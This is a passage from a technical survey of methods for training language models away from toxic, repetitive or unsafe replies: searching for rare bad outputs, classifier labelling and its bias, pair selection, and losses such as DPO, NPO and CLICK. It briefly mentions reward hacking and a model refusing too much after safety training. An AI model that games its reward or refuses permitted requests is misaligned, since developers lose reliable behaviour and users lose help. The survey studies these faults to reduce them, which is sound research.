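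They then used the unsafe replies as negatives in reinforcement learning, with the model's own refusals as positives. Before training, the model gave at least one unsafe reply in 64 samples for 75% of the test prompts. Training lowered this to 36% with negatives from ordinary sampling, 41% with negatives from diverse beam search, and 24% with negatives from the varied search. This is direct evidence that covering more kinds of fault improves training. But the comparison did not measure helpfulness, so some of the gain could come from the model refusing too much. The search also has limits. With a 32-billion-parameter model, even 1,024 complete samples per prompt produced an unsafe reply for only 56% of prompts in one test set.

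Difficult prompts, like those used for CLICK and RePULSe, make bad replies more common. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) describes a way to build DPO pairs from them. The positive is the model's reply to a plain prompt, and the negative is its reply to the same prompt wrapped in text that tends to provoke the fault. Both are used in training as replies to the wrapped prompt, so the negative is a reply the model actually gave to that prompt. Whether the plain prompt also becomes safer depends on how well the training generalizes.

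The method that takes the least compute is to instruct the model to give a bad answer, then remove the instruction and treat the answer as a negative for the original prompt. *Icon²* (2025), which proposes a competing method, warns that this gives little fine-grained control and encourages reward hacking, where a model scores well without doing what the developer wants. The answer may also be extremely unlikely without the instruction, in which case its importance weight would be tiny and training against it would barely reduce q.

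Activation steering makes harmful replies more common by adding a fixed vector to the model's internal activations, so it needs neither an instruction nor a second trained model. Angell and colleagues kept the steered model close to the original by mixing the two models' next-token probabilities, or by switching to the original after the first few tokens. With importance weighting, their estimates matched those from ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. They used the samples to measure risk, but the same replies could serve as negatives.

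### Work since RePULSe

Some related training methods concentrate on the worst samples without a separate proposal. *TAP* (2026), a method for AI agents, weights each attempt in a group by exp(βr), where r is the attempt's reward and β is negative, so the worst attempts count most. If every attempt gets the same reward, the weights are equal and the update is zero, so a fault that never appears in the group is still not corrected. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method that maximizes the average reward among the worst fraction of replies. Zhao and colleagues had already objected that this wastes samples, because training on the worst 1% means throwing away the other 99%.

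Researchers have continued to study proposals mainly as a way to measure rare failures. Yang and colleagues train a proposal that has no bad examples to learn from by using a substitute signal, which is available even when the bad event never occurs. For an unwanted word, the signal is the probability the model assigns to that word at each position. This worked for events as rare as one in a billion on models of about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters. Most of their tests concerned particular words, for which such a signal is easy to find, but it is harder to think of one for an invented fact.

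## Labelling the outputs and choosing the pairs

Sampling and searching produce a pool of replies to each prompt. The developer must then decide which replies are bad, and which good reply to compare with each bad one. Both decisions affect what the model learns, because a contrastive loss depends only on the resulting pairs.

### Binary labels and graded scores

A label can be binary (good or bad) or a graded score, such as a classifier's estimate that a reply has a 93% chance of being toxic. Zheng and colleagues used binary labels for CLICK partly to avoid copying errors in a classifier's exact scores. They also wanted the method to work with human annotators, who can give only yes-or-no answers or a few levels.

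Their label for repetition starts from a graded score, the diversity of a text:

diversity = (1 − r₂)(1 − r₃)(1 − r₄)

Here r₂ is the share of two-token sequences that are repeats, and r₃ and r₄ are the shares for three- and four-token sequences. A text with shares of 10%, 5% and 2% scores 0.84 and counts as good, while one with 20%, 10% and 5% scores 0.68 and counts as bad. The cut-off is 0.75 because 5% of the human-written passages in the training data score below it, so the rule would reject those passages too. It also gives the same label to a text that scores 0.74 and one that scores 0.04, which was GPT-2's diversity score under greedy decoding after ordinary fine-tuning.

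Graded labels keep that information, but whether they help depends on the loss. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) compared binary labels with graded ones, which give the probability that one reply is better than the other, on a planning task. With 30% of the labels flipped, DPO with binary labels won 79.6% of comparisons against the language model PaLM 2-L. One method with graded labels won 81.1%, and another won only 70.6%. Binary labels therefore seem a reasonable default for faults that are either present or absent.

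### False alarms and misses

A label function can flag a harmless reply (a false alarm) or pass a bad one (a miss). Statisticians call these errors false positives and false negatives, but "positive" and "negative" already have other meanings here. A false alarm puts a harmless reply among the negatives, so training makes it less likely. A miss puts a bad reply among the positives, where training may make it more likely.

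CLICK's toxicity classifier, a 125-million-parameter RoBERTa model, agreed with the human labels on 82.1% of test utterances. Suppose a classifier is right 82% of the time on toxic and harmless replies alike, and labels 1,000 replies:

| | 25% of replies toxic | 1% of replies toxic |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic, flagged | 205 | 8 |
| Harmless, flagged (false alarms) | 135 | 178 |
| Harmless, passed | 615 | 812 |
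| Toxic, passed (misses) | 45 | 2 |
| Share of flagged replies that are harmless | 40% | 96% |

The rarer the fault, the less a developer can trust the negatives. Current detectors still have this problem. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026), a study of online discussions about AI, reports that its toxicity detector flagged 3.1% of posts in general AI communities, while humans labelled 1.8% as toxic. Even if the detector caught every toxic post, at least 42% of the posts it flagged were false alarms. Most of its errors seem to be on posts at the boundary between strong criticism and toxicity.

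Pairing reduces the damage somewhat. With the numbers in the 25% column and random pairing, 56% of pairs would correctly compare a toxic reply with a harmless one. Another 37% would compare two harmless replies, 4% would compare two toxic ones, and only 3% would be the wrong way round. If the errors are random, a pair of equally harmless replies is right half the time. The pairs would then be about as good as a clean set with 23% of its labels flipped.

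DPO tolerates that much random noise fairly well. *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (2026) reports, for one group of tests, that DPO's win rate against the fine-tuned starting model was 85.4% with clean labels, 80.4% with 20% of them flipped and 69.8% with 40% flipped. Dr.DPO, a variant built to withstand noise, scored 88.2%, 88.2% and 81.6%. *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (2024) found a similar curve, in which each extra 10 percentage points of noise lowered performance by less than 10 points when noise was below 30%, but could lower it by 20 to 30 points when noise was above 40%. These experiments flipped labels on purpose. A classifier's errors usually follow a pattern, so they don't average out as random errors do.

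### Bias against text that mentions minorities

Suppose a classifier tends to flag harmless replies that mention gay people. Many pairs of harmless replies will then have a negative that mentions gay people and a positive that doesn't, and the model will learn to avoid the subject. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that their classifier may overestimate toxicity when a prompt or reply mentions a minority.

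Researchers have known about this bias for years. *Why Policy Prompts Are Not Enough* (2026) summarizes earlier findings that harmless uses of words such as "gay", "Muslim" or "Jewish" raise a classifier's false alarm rate, and that classifiers often mistake African American English and reclaimed slurs for hate speech. Replacing a small classifier with a large language model doesn't necessarily solve the problem. *When to Invoke* (2026) describes language-model moderators as too sensitive to mentions of minorities and not sensitive enough to indirect attacks on majority groups.

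The bias has partly changed form in recent models. In *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, Wang and Song (2026) tested four current language models on 421 sentence templates, changing only which of seven groups each sentence named. Most of the differences in false alarms between groups disappeared. The differences in the full benchmark come mainly from reclaimed slurs, which it includes for only some groups. But two of the models missed hateful statements about women more often than the same statements about other groups, by 8.3 and 4.4 percentage points. In 22 of the 30 templates where the worse model made this error, it described the statement about women as personal dislike or as aimed at an individual, but treated the same sentence about another group as an attack on a protected group. All four models scored above 95% on balanced accuracy, the average of their accuracy on hateful and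 harmless statements, so this measure alone would not have revealed the problem.

In contrastive training, misses like these would put sexist replies among the positives. A clearer definition may not help much, since giving the models a definition of hate speech that listed sex as a protected characteristic did not close the gap. A second classifier may not help much either, since all four models were wrong about the same item 9.5 times as often as they would be if their errors were independent. Before training, a developer can test a label function the same way, by swapping the group named in a sample of replies and checking whether the label changes.

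Human evaluation of the trained model is a weaker safeguard. Zheng and colleagues asked people which of two replies was less toxic, more fluent or more relevant. Such comparisons can confirm that toxicity fell, but they might not reveal that a model no longer generated text about some groups of people.

### CLICK's pairing rule

For the toxicity experiment with BlenderBot, Zheng and colleagues used the provocative conversations in the Bot-Adversarial Dialogue dataset. Its training set has 34,637 chatbot replies, of which people labelled only 8,241 as non-toxic. They used those 8,241 for ordinary likelihood training. For the contrastive pairs, they sampled BlenderBot's own replies to all of the prompts and made at most five pairs per prompt.

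For each negative, the rule considers only the positives that the model finds less likely than that negative, and picks the most likely of them. Suppose six replies to a prompt, ranked from most to least likely, have these labels:

| Rank | Label | Paired with |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Positive | – |
| 2 | Negative | 4 |
| 3 | Negative | 4 |
| 4 | Positive | 2 and 3 |
| 5 | Negative | 6 |
| 6 | Positive | 5 |

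The negatives at ranks 2 and 3 could each be paired with the positive at rank 4 or rank 6, and rank 4 is the more likely of the two. For the negative at rank 5, the only less likely positive is at rank 6. The three pairs are therefore 2/4, 3/4 and 5/6, and the positive at rank 1 is not used.

The rule needs an exception for a negative with no positive ranked below it, such as a negative at rank 6 with positives at ranks 1 to 5. The CLICK paper falls back on the least likely positive, but gives the condition as all positives being less likely than the negative. The ordinary rule already works in that case, so the condition should almost certainly read "more likely". The fallback then makes sense, because the least likely positive is the one closest to the negative (rank 5 in the example).

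Zheng and colleagues gave two reasons for the rule. If the positive is already more likely than the negative, it doesn't need a further advantage, and raising its probability may lead to overfitting. If the positive is much less likely, it may be less fluent or relevant. Training on the pair could then teach the model about fluency instead of toxicity, and would also raise the probability of poor text.

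### What the ablation found

To test the rule, the team trained otherwise identical models with three other ways of choosing the positive example. They did this for toxicity, repetition, and a task in which a 774-million-parameter GPT-2 had to continue negative prompts in a positive tone.

| Positive chosen for each negative | Chance of a toxic reply in 25 | Repeated three-token sequences | Positive continuations of negative prompts |
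|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely of those below the negative (CLICK) | 0.084 | 7.4% | 85.8% |
| Random | 0.105 | 22.7% | 84.0% |
| Random, from those below the negative | 0.105 | 25.1% | 83.8% |
| Least likely | 0.200 | 35.7% | 80.6% |

CLICK's rule performed best on all three tasks. Its advantage over random pairing is large for repetition but uncertain for toxicity, where the difference of 0.021 on about 1,300 test prompts is slightly less than two standard errors. Even the worst rule did much better than no contrastive training, where the chance of a toxic reply was 0.450 and the share of repeated three-token sequences was 65.2%.

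The results give little support for excluding positives that are already more likely than the negative. Unlike random pairing, the third rule excludes them, but this made no difference to toxicity and slightly increased repetition. Excluding them made the text more fluent on the sentiment task, where perplexity as measured by a larger model fell from 82 to 74, but on the toxicity task perplexity rose from 6.5 to 6.9.

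The evidence against very unlikely positives is stronger. Among the three rules that favour positives less likely than the negative, results got worse on every task as the positive became less likely. Perplexity also rose from 6.5 to 7.4 on toxicity and from 57 to 109 on sentiment. It did not follow this pattern on repetition, because the models that repeated themselves less were also worse at predicting human text, a side effect of the training itself.

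The benefit may come from pairing each negative with a positive of similar likelihood, whether or not the positive is the less likely of the two. The ablation doesn't rule this out, because none of the alternatives chose the closest positive on either side. Length could also play a part, since CLICK adds up log-probabilities without dividing by the number of tokens, and long replies therefore tend to rank low. This means the least likely positive is often a long one, and pairing replies of similar likelihood probably also makes their lengths more similar.

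The number of pairs mattered less than their composition. When the team varied the maximum number of pairs per prompt from one to five, more pairs did not generally reduce toxicity further, but they lowered perplexity. The team suggests that one pair was enough to teach the model what to avoid, and that the extra positives, which were mostly fluent, high-probability replies, kept its text predictable.

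Training on a pair of very similar replies can make both less likely, so some developers filter out pairs whose hidden states (the network's internal representations) are similar.

### Choosing pairs by reward

Most later work on DPO chooses pairs by reward, not likelihood, and usually pairs the best reply with the worst. Xiao and colleagues tested the alternatives systematically. For each prompt, they used the mean and standard deviation of the rewards to pick replies at seven points, from the worst to the best, which gave 21 possible pairs. The table shows AlpacaEval 2 win rates for Llama-3-8B-Instruct with 400 replies per prompt and the best reply always used as the positive.

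| Reward of the negative | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|
| Lowest of the 400 | 42.0 |
| 2 standard deviations below the mean | 49.1 |
| 1 standard deviation below | 48.3 |
| At the mean | 48.2 |
| 1 standard deviation above | 42.3 |
| 2 standard deviations above | 28.4 |

Xiao and colleagues recommend using a reply two standard deviations below the mean as the negative. But win rates differ by less than one point for negatives anywhere from there up to the mean, so any ordinary or moderately bad reply seems to work about equally well. Their practical recipe supports this. It uses the worst of five random replies as the negative and the best of the whole pool as the positive. The worst of five is on average only about 1.2 standard deviations below the mean, yet the recipe generally kept improving as the pool grew to 200. Negatives almost as good as the positive gave the worst results.

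*What Matters in Data for DPO?* attributes most of the gain to better positives. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on replies, mostly from other models, that a reward model had sorted into five levels of quality. With the best reply as the positive, changing the negative from the second-best reply to the worst raised the win rate from 33.6% to 36.5%. With the worst reply as the negative, changing the positive from the second-worst reply to the best raised the win rate from 25.8% to 36.5%. In a separate test with identical positives, choosing worse negatives added only 0.8 to 1.4 points.

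Other experiments support choosing pairs with the widest gap. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) gathered replies from 30 models and trained an 8-billion-parameter model on pairs chosen in various ways. Pairing the best reply with the worst raised the average score on four benchmarks by 0.111, compared with 0.046 for random pairs and about 0.02 for methods that tended to select two good replies. The advantage over random pairs came entirely from truthfulness and AlpacaEval 2. Best-worst pairs did no better on mathematics and did worse on following precise instructions. They also have better positives than random pairs, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the negative.

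The size and origin of the pool probably explain much of the disagreement. The worst reply from 30 different models may be typical of a weak model, whereas the worst of 400 replies from one model is an outlier. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (Pukdee and Balcan, 2026) supports this explanation with a theoretical result that drawing more candidates widens the gap within each pair but reduces connectivity, meaning how well the comparisons link different replies. If every pair consists of extremes, the data provide little information about how to rank the replies in between.

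Very wide gaps can also waste training effort. *Instruction Quality Matters* (2026) notes that DPO's update shrinks toward zero once the model clearly prefers the positive, so the model learns little from pairs that are too easy. Once a developer has excluded near-ties, the exact choice of gap may not matter much. *Visual Preference Optimization with Rubric Rewards* (2026) compared the widest, narrowest and random gaps, all above a minimum, for a model that handles images and text. The average scores were 61.0, 60.0 and 60.8.

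Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Smaller Models, Better Rejects*, report a result that seems to conflict with CLICK's preference for replies of similar likelihood. They generated eight wrong answers to each programming problem and chose one as the negative, with a correct answer from GPT-4o as the positive. For a 14-billion-parameter model, choosing wrong answers to which it assigned a lower likelihood gave a success rate of 63.14%, against 61.88% for more likely ones. The two sets of chosen answers passed equal shares of the tests and had similar lengths. Cai and colleagues suggest that likely wrong answers are often almost correct and share too much with the correct one.

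That experiment measured how well a model solves problems, and most of the others in this group measured general helpfulness. Removing a particular fault is a different goal, and the choice of negatives can matter much more for it. Pan and colleagues derive the distribution that minimizes the DPO loss when positives and negatives are independent samples:

P(y | x) ∝ P_ref(y | x) · (P₊(y | x) / P₋(y | x))^(1/β)

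Here P_ref is the reference model's probability for a reply, P₊ and P₋ are the reply's frequencies among the positives and negatives, and β controls how strongly training holds the model near the reference. Suppose insults make up 10% of the reference model's replies and 1% of the positives, and β is 1. If the negatives are ordinary samples from the reference model, 10% of them are insults too, and the ideal trained model produces 1% insults, the same rate as the positives. If 40% of the negatives are insults, the trained model's rate falls to about 0.2%. Negatives chosen only for low reward might contain few insults, so training on them could improve helpfulness without reducing insults much.

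### Which pairs to use

When a classifier or rule can detect a fault, such as toxicity or repetition, the replies it flags should be the negatives. CLICK's rule is a sensible way to choose the positives, because it pairs replies that differ in the fault but have similar likelihoods. Random pairing is an acceptable substitute, at least for toxicity, if computing the likelihoods is inconvenient. If the fault is rare, most flagged replies may be false alarms, so checking the negatives by hand is likely to help more than refining the pairing rule.

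For general quality, where a reward model can rank replies but nothing marks them as bad, pairing the best and worst of about five replies is a good starting point. With a much larger pool, the developer should keep the best reply as the positive but take the negative from nearer the middle. More elaborate selection may not be worth the effort. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) compared random pairs with pairs chosen by the model's uncertainty and found little reason to prefer the uncertainty-based pairs.

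Wrong answers in mathematics need a filter that removes both those that are too wrong and those that are not wrong enough. *Hard Negative Sample-Augmented DPO Post-Training for Small Language Models* (2025) describes a filter that discards answers that are completely off track and keeps those with a wrongness score between 0.3 and 0.7. It reduced about 600,000 solutions to about 10,000 pairs.

Some prompts have no good reply in the pool, so even the highest-ranked reply is not a suitable positive. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026), which describes a family of language models, still pairs the highest-scoring reply with the lowest, but for safety data it requires the best reply to score above 3 and the gap to be at least 1 point. It also drops pairs in which one reply is more than 1.5 times as long as the other, so that the model doesn't learn to prefer a particular length. If a prompt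 fails these tests, the developer has to get a positive from elsewhere, such as a person or another model, or leave the prompt out.

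## The loss functions and how hard each one pushes

Once a developer has chosen the pairs, the loss function determines how hard each training step pushes down the probability of a negative, and when it stops pushing. The push must last long enough to make the negative unlikely, but it can ruin the model if it never ends.

The size of a push is the derivative of the loss with respect to the log-probability of a reply or the logit of a single token. Most of the examples below use one pair of replies, a toxic one with a log-probability of −30 and a harmless one with a log-probability of −38. The toxic reply's log-probability is 8 higher at the start, so the model is about 3,000 times as likely to produce it.

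### Likelihood with its sign reversed

Supervised fine-tuning minimizes −log P(y | x) to make a good reply more likely. The simplest way to make a bad reply less likely is to reverse the sign and minimize

L = log P(y⁻ | x)

where y⁻ is the negative. This needs only negatives. Researchers usually call it gradient ascent, because it climbs the ordinary loss instead of descending it.

The derivative of the loss with respect to log P(y⁻ | x) is always 1, so the push is as strong when the log-probability is −300 as when it is −30. The loss also has no minimum, because a log-probability can fall without limit. For a single token with probability p, the downward push on its logit is 1 − p, which grows as the token becomes less likely. Ordinary fine-tuning pushes the correct token's logit up with the same strength, 1 − p, so its push fades as training raises p.

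Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, used gradient ascent to make Llama-2-7B-chat forget facts about invented authors. When the model had to forget 1% of the authors, the results were best at the sixth update and then got much worse. The model moved far from its starting point and began to write gibberish. Stopping early can prevent this, but the best time to stop varied between tasks without a clear pattern.

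RePULSe applies a weighted version of this push to the rare bad replies it finds, which may be one reason it worked best with a small coefficient.

### Unlikelihood training

Welleck and colleagues' unlikelihood loss penalizes a bad token according to its probability p:

L = −log(1 − p)

The loss reaches its minimum of zero when p is zero. Its derivative with respect to p is 1/(1 − p), and the derivative of p with respect to the token's own logit is p(1 − p). Multiplying the two shows that the push on the logit equals p. The push therefore shrinks as the bad token becomes less likely, from 0.5 at a probability of 0.5 to 0.001 at a probability of 0.001.

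Ordinary fine-tuning also pushes every incorrect token down by p, so unlikelihood training pushes a bad token down no harder than fine-tuning pushes any incorrect one. But unlikelihood training applies this push at positions inside bad text, which ordinary fine-tuning never includes.

The loss works on tokens, so a developer must decide which tokens are bad. For repetition, a rule can identify them. *Implicit Unlikelihood Training* (2021) describes the sequence-level version, which samples a continuation from the model and penalizes each token that belongs to a repeated run of words. Training alternates equally between these updates and ordinary likelihood updates. For toxicity, the label usually covers the whole reply, so the loss penalizes every token in it, including "the" and "are".

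A less obvious problem arises when several tokens count as bad at the same position. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *A Simple Contrastive Learning Objective for Alleviating Neural Text Degeneration*, derived the push on one bad token when there are others:

p · (1 − Σ p′/(1 − p′))

The sum runs over the other bad tokens, each with its own probability p′. Suppose two bad tokens have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.1. For the second one, the sum is 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, and the push is 0.1 × (1 − 1.5) = −0.05. Because the push is negative, the loss makes this bad token more likely. Lowering the first token's probability frees a lot of probability for other tokens, and the loss does too little to keep the second from taking some of it. A sampled toxic reply has only one token at each position, so the problem mainly affects methods that penalize a list of earlier words.

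### CRINGE

Jiang and colleagues proposed comparing the bad tokens with the correct next token instead of penalizing them alone. They tested this on GPT-2 small with greedy decoding. Ordinary training produced text in which 50.9% of four-token sequences were repeats. Token-level unlikelihood lowered this to 33.9%, and adding the sequence-level version lowered it to 14.4%. The contrastive loss gave 0.8%, slightly below the 1.1% in human text. However, their loss requires the correct token at each position, which nobody knows for a toxic reply.

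Adolphs, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *The Cringe Loss*, solved this by taking the alternative from the model itself. At each position of a negative, their method finds the model's k most likely tokens, leaves out the bad one if it is among them, and samples one of the rest in proportion to its probability. The loss is

L = log(1 + exp(s⁻ − s⁺))

where s⁻ is the logit of the bad token and s⁺ the logit of the sampled one. The method pushes the bad token's logit down and the other token's logit up by the same amount:

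p⁻ / (p⁻ + p⁺)

The CRINGE push depends only on the ratio between the probabilities of the bad token and the sampled alternative. Suppose the bad token has probability 0.01 and the alternative has 0.05, as can happen where many words would fit. Unlikelihood gives a push of 0.01, while CRINGE gives 0.17. If the alternative has probability 0.9 instead, the CRINGE push is also only about 0.01. The push shrinks as the bad token becomes much less likely than the alternatives, but it never reaches zero.

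CRINGE therefore needs no paired positives, although Adolphs and colleagues also trained on separate good examples in the ordinary way. They acknowledge that the method relies on the model being good enough to produce reasonable alternatives. If the model's other likely tokens also begin insults, the loss can replace one insult with another.

### A hinge on whole replies

SLiC and CLICK compare the log-probabilities of complete replies. With y⁺ as the positive and γ as the margin, the loss is

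L = max(0, γ + log P(y⁻ | x) − log P(y⁺ | x))

For the example pair with a margin of 20, the loss is 20 − 30 + 38 = 28. It pushes the negative's log-probability down and the positive's up, each with a constant strength of 1, until the positive's is 20 higher. The push then drops to zero, and this shape gives the hinge loss its name.

The loss depends only on the gap between the log-probabilities of the positive and negative outputs. It is zero if the negative falls to −50 and the positive rises to −30, but it is also zero if the negative falls to −70 and the positive falls to −50, which makes both less likely.

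A lead of 20 means that the positive is about 485 million times as likely as the negative, which is less extreme than it sounds when the gap adds up over a whole reply. Zheng and colleagues tried margins from 5 to 20 for toxicity and chose 20, the largest, so a still larger one might have worked better. They used 15 for sentiment and repetition. Larger margins reduced toxicity further but made the text slightly less fluent, as did giving the contrastive loss more weight relative to the ordinary language-modelling loss.

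They argue that comparing whole replies lets the model concentrate on the tokens that cause the fault. The derivatives show how this can happen. Suppose a toxic reply contains the words "you are an idiot", and the model gives "are" a probability of 0.70 and "idiot" a probability of 0.05.

| Token | Probability | Push from unlikelihood | Push from the hinge |
|---|---|---|---|
| are | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
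| idiot | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.95 |

The hinge loss pushes hardest on surprising words, whereas unlikelihood loss pushes hardest on predictable ones. A surprising word isn't necessarily offensive, so the hinge would push just as hard on a harmless but unexpected name. Including a positive reply helps because, if both replies start with the same words, the pushes on those words cancel exactly and training acts only on the part where the replies differ.

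### Ranking many candidates

BRIO applies the hinge to a ranked list instead of a single pair. Liu and colleagues sort the candidate summaries from best to worst by their similarity to a human summary, and add up a hinge loss for every pair:

L = Σᵢ Σⱼ₍ⱼ₎₍>ᵢ₎ max(0, f(Sⱼ) − f(Sᵢ) + (j − i)λ)

Here Sᵢ is the candidate at rank i, f is its log-probability adjusted for length, and λ is the margin between neighbouring ranks. The margin grows with the difference in rank. With 16 candidates there are 120 pairs, and the margin between the best and the worst is 15λ.

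Suppose three candidates, from best to worst, have scores of −1.20, −1.00 and −1.05, and λ is 0.1. The best should lead the second by 0.1 but trails it by 0.2, for a loss of 0.30. It should lead the third by 0.2 but trails it by 0.15, for a loss of 0.35. The second should lead the third by 0.1 but leads it by only 0.05, for a loss of 0.05. The total loss is 0.70. It pushes the best candidate's score up twice and the worst candidate's score down twice, while the middle candidate's one upward and one downward push cancel.

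A candidate can be the positive in one pair and the negative in another. Its total push depends on how many of its pairs still fall short of their margins, and training on the list stops when no pair in the list does. This makes good use of graded scores but is less suitable for a fault such as toxicity, where two harmless replies may have no meaningful ranking.

Liu and colleagues found that a model trained only on the ranking loss could still rank summaries but no longer generate them, so they added the ordinary likelihood loss.

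### Direct preference optimization

DPO comes from a different starting point. In reinforcement learning from human preferences, developers usually maximize the average reward minus β times the KL divergence from a reference model. Rafailov and colleagues start from the known solution to this problem:

P(y | x) = P_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

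r(x, y) = β log(P(y | x) / P_ref(y | x)) + β log Z(x)

Computing Z(x) would require a sum over every possible reply. But the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards, and Z(x) is the same for both replies to a prompt, so it cancels out. The DPO loss is the negative logarithm of the resulting probability that people prefer the positive:

L = −log σ(β · G), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z))

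G is how much the log-probability gap between the positive output y⁺ and the negative output y⁻ has grown since the start of training. It equals log(P(y⁺ | x)/P_ref(y⁺ | x)) minus the same expression for y⁻.

Before training, the model and the reference model are identical, so G is 0 and the loss is −log 0.5, or 0.69. The loss pushes the positive's log-probability up and the negative's down, each with strength β · σ(−βG). This strength starts at β/2 and can never exceed β. With β = 0.1, once the gap has grown by 20 (G = 20), the loss is 0.13 and the push has fallen to 12% of its maximum. When G reaches 50, the push is below 1% of its maximum, though it never reaches zero.

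A larger β makes the push stronger at first but also makes it fade sooner. With β = 1, the push is already negligible after a growth of 20. Optimizers such as AdamW rescale the gradients, so the absolute size of a pair's push often matters less than its size relative to the pushes from other pairs in the data.

DPO needs pairs and a reference model, but no margin. Unlike the hinge's, its push does not depend on which reply was ahead at the start. If the negative starts 30 ahead of the positive in log-probability and the positive then gains 20 on it, the DPO push falls to 0.12 of its maximum, even though the negative is still 10 ahead, or about 22,000 times as likely. A hinge with a margin of 20 would keep pushing at full strength until the positive was 20 ahead, a total gain of 50. This matters for pairs like CLICK's, most of which start with the negative ahead.

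The fading seems to be important. Without the weight σ(−βG), the negative part of the loss would be reversed likelihood again, and Rafailov and colleagues report that the model can then degenerate. They also compared DPO with a baseline that raises the probability of the preferred reply and lowers that of the rejected one. They call this baseline "Unlikelihood", but from their description it seems closer to reversed likelihood than to Welleck and colleagues' token loss. In a test with GPT-2-large on the sentiment of film reviews, DPO achieved a higher reward than this baseline and the other methods at every distance from the reference model.

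DPO always gives the positive and negative parts the same weight, which may not be ideal. In their 2026 study of negative learning, Wang and colleagues found that removing the negative part early in training lowered the win rate, as did removing the positive part late in training. Gradually shifting weight from the positive part to the negative part improved on standard DPO for the models they tested, including one with 8 billion parameters.

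### Negative preference optimization

Some prompts have no suitable positive. Negative preference optimization (NPO) handles this by dropping the positive from the DPO loss. Zhang and colleagues write it as

L = (2/β) · log(1 + (P(y⁻ | x) / P_ref(y⁻ | x))^β)

NPO pushes on the negative's log-probability with strength 2σ(−βF), where F is how far that log-probability has fallen since the start of training. The strength is 1 at first, the same as for reversed likelihood. With β = 0.1, it drops to 0.24 once the log-probability has fallen by 20. As β approaches zero, the strength stays close to 1 and NPO turns into reversed likelihood.

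Fading has a large effect over many steps. For simplicity, suppose each step lowers the log-probability by exactly the size of the push.

| Fall in log-probability | Steps with reversed likelihood | Steps with NPO, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 42 |
| 40 | 40 | 288 |
| 100 | 100 | about 110,000 |

Zhang and colleagues proved a similar result for a simple classifier. The parameters move away from their starting values in proportion to the number of training steps with reversed likelihood, but only in proportion to the logarithm of that number with NPO. NPO doesn't have a stopping point, but training for too long does much less damage than it does with reversed likelihood.

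Their experiments support this. They tested whether the model behaved as if it had never seen the forgotten authors by comparing it with a model trained without them. When they removed 5% of the authors, only versions of NPO passed. At 10%, only NPO combined with ordinary training on the remaining authors passed while keeping most of the model's other abilities. The negatives were memorized answers that GPT-4 had written, not the model's own samples, so the results may not carry over exactly to toxic replies.

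A badly chosen positive can teach the model a stock reply. When Zhang and colleagues used DPO with "I don't know" as the positive in the same experiments, the model tended to give that answer to common-knowledge questions too. NPO, which uses no positive, avoids this problem, but the developer also gives up control over what replaces the negative.

### One pair under four losses

The table shows how hard each loss pushes on the negative in four possible states of the example pair, as a share of that loss's maximum push. The hinge uses a margin of 20, and DPO and NPO use β = 0.1.

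| Negative | Positive | Reversed likelihood | Hinge | DPO | NPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −30 | −38 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| −45 | −33 | 1 | 1 | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| −50 | −30 | 1 | 0 | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| −70 | −50 | 1 | 0 | 0.06 | 0.02 |

In the second state, the positive leads by 12. DPO already pushes much less than at the start, while the hinge pushes just as hard. In the third state, the hinge has stopped pushing and DPO still pushes weakly. Neither DPO's push nor the hinge's differs between the last two states, although the positive is e²⁰ times less likely in the last one. NPO's push does differ, but only because the negative has fallen further.

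The hinge loss is the easiest to interpret, because the developer chooses the margin and the loss stops pushing on a pair once it reaches that margin. But a mislabelled pair gets pushed at full strength until then. DPO also pushes harder on a pair that is moving the wrong way, up to a maximum, so it doesn't ignore mislabelled pairs either.

### Long and short replies

A sequence log-probability is a sum over tokens, so longer replies tend to score lower. In a loss that uses these sums, the longer of two replies gets a lower score even when both have the same average log-probability per token.

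Suppose the toxic reply in the example has 15 tokens and the harmless one has 25. Divided by length, their log-probabilities are −2.00 and −1.52 per token. The order has reversed, and the harmless reply is now ahead. BRIO uses an adjustable version of this:

f(S) = log P(S) / |S|^α

where |S| is the number of tokens. With α = 0 this is the plain sum, and with α = 1 it is the average per token. At α = 0.5, the two replies score −7.75 and −7.60, which is almost a tie. Liu and colleagues normalize because it is standard practice when comparing outputs of different lengths.

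Length normalization also changes how hard the loss pushes on each token. When token log-probabilities are summed, every token counts equally, so a long reply has more influence than a short one. When they are averaged, each token counts for 1/15 in the 15-token reply and 1/25 in the 25-token reply. The pushes on shared opening words therefore no longer cancel completely when the replies differ in length. The margin also needs rescaling, since a gap of 20 per token would be far too large.

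Without normalization, a fixed margin is more demanding for short replies. To lower the total log-probability of a 20-token reply by 20, training must reduce the log-probability of each token by an average of 1, which cuts a token's probability by 63%. For a 100-token reply, the average reduction is 0.2 per token, an 18% cut. A developer who wants the same strictness at all lengths should normalize, or at least pair replies of similar length.

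DPO's reference model partly fixes the length problem. Both replies start with a log-ratio of zero whatever their length, so a long positive doesn't start at a disadvantage. But DPO still sums changes over all tokens, so a small change per token adds up to a large change in a long reply, and the push weakens sooner.

### CLICK against its baselines

Zheng and colleagues compared several of these methods in their 2023 experiment with BlenderBot. Toxicity is again the chance that at least one of 25 replies is toxic. Perplexity, measured by a larger model, indicates how unnatural the text is. Diversity is the number of different two-token sequences in the replies, divided by length.

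| Method | Toxicity | Perplexity | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on clean data | 0.450 | 5.23 | 0.40 |
| Unlikelihood | 0.453 | 6.32 | 0.42 |
| CRINGE | 0.437 | 9.06 | 0.42 |
| Director | 0.164 | 7.93 | 0.26 |
| CLICK | 0.084 | 6.48 | 0.49 |

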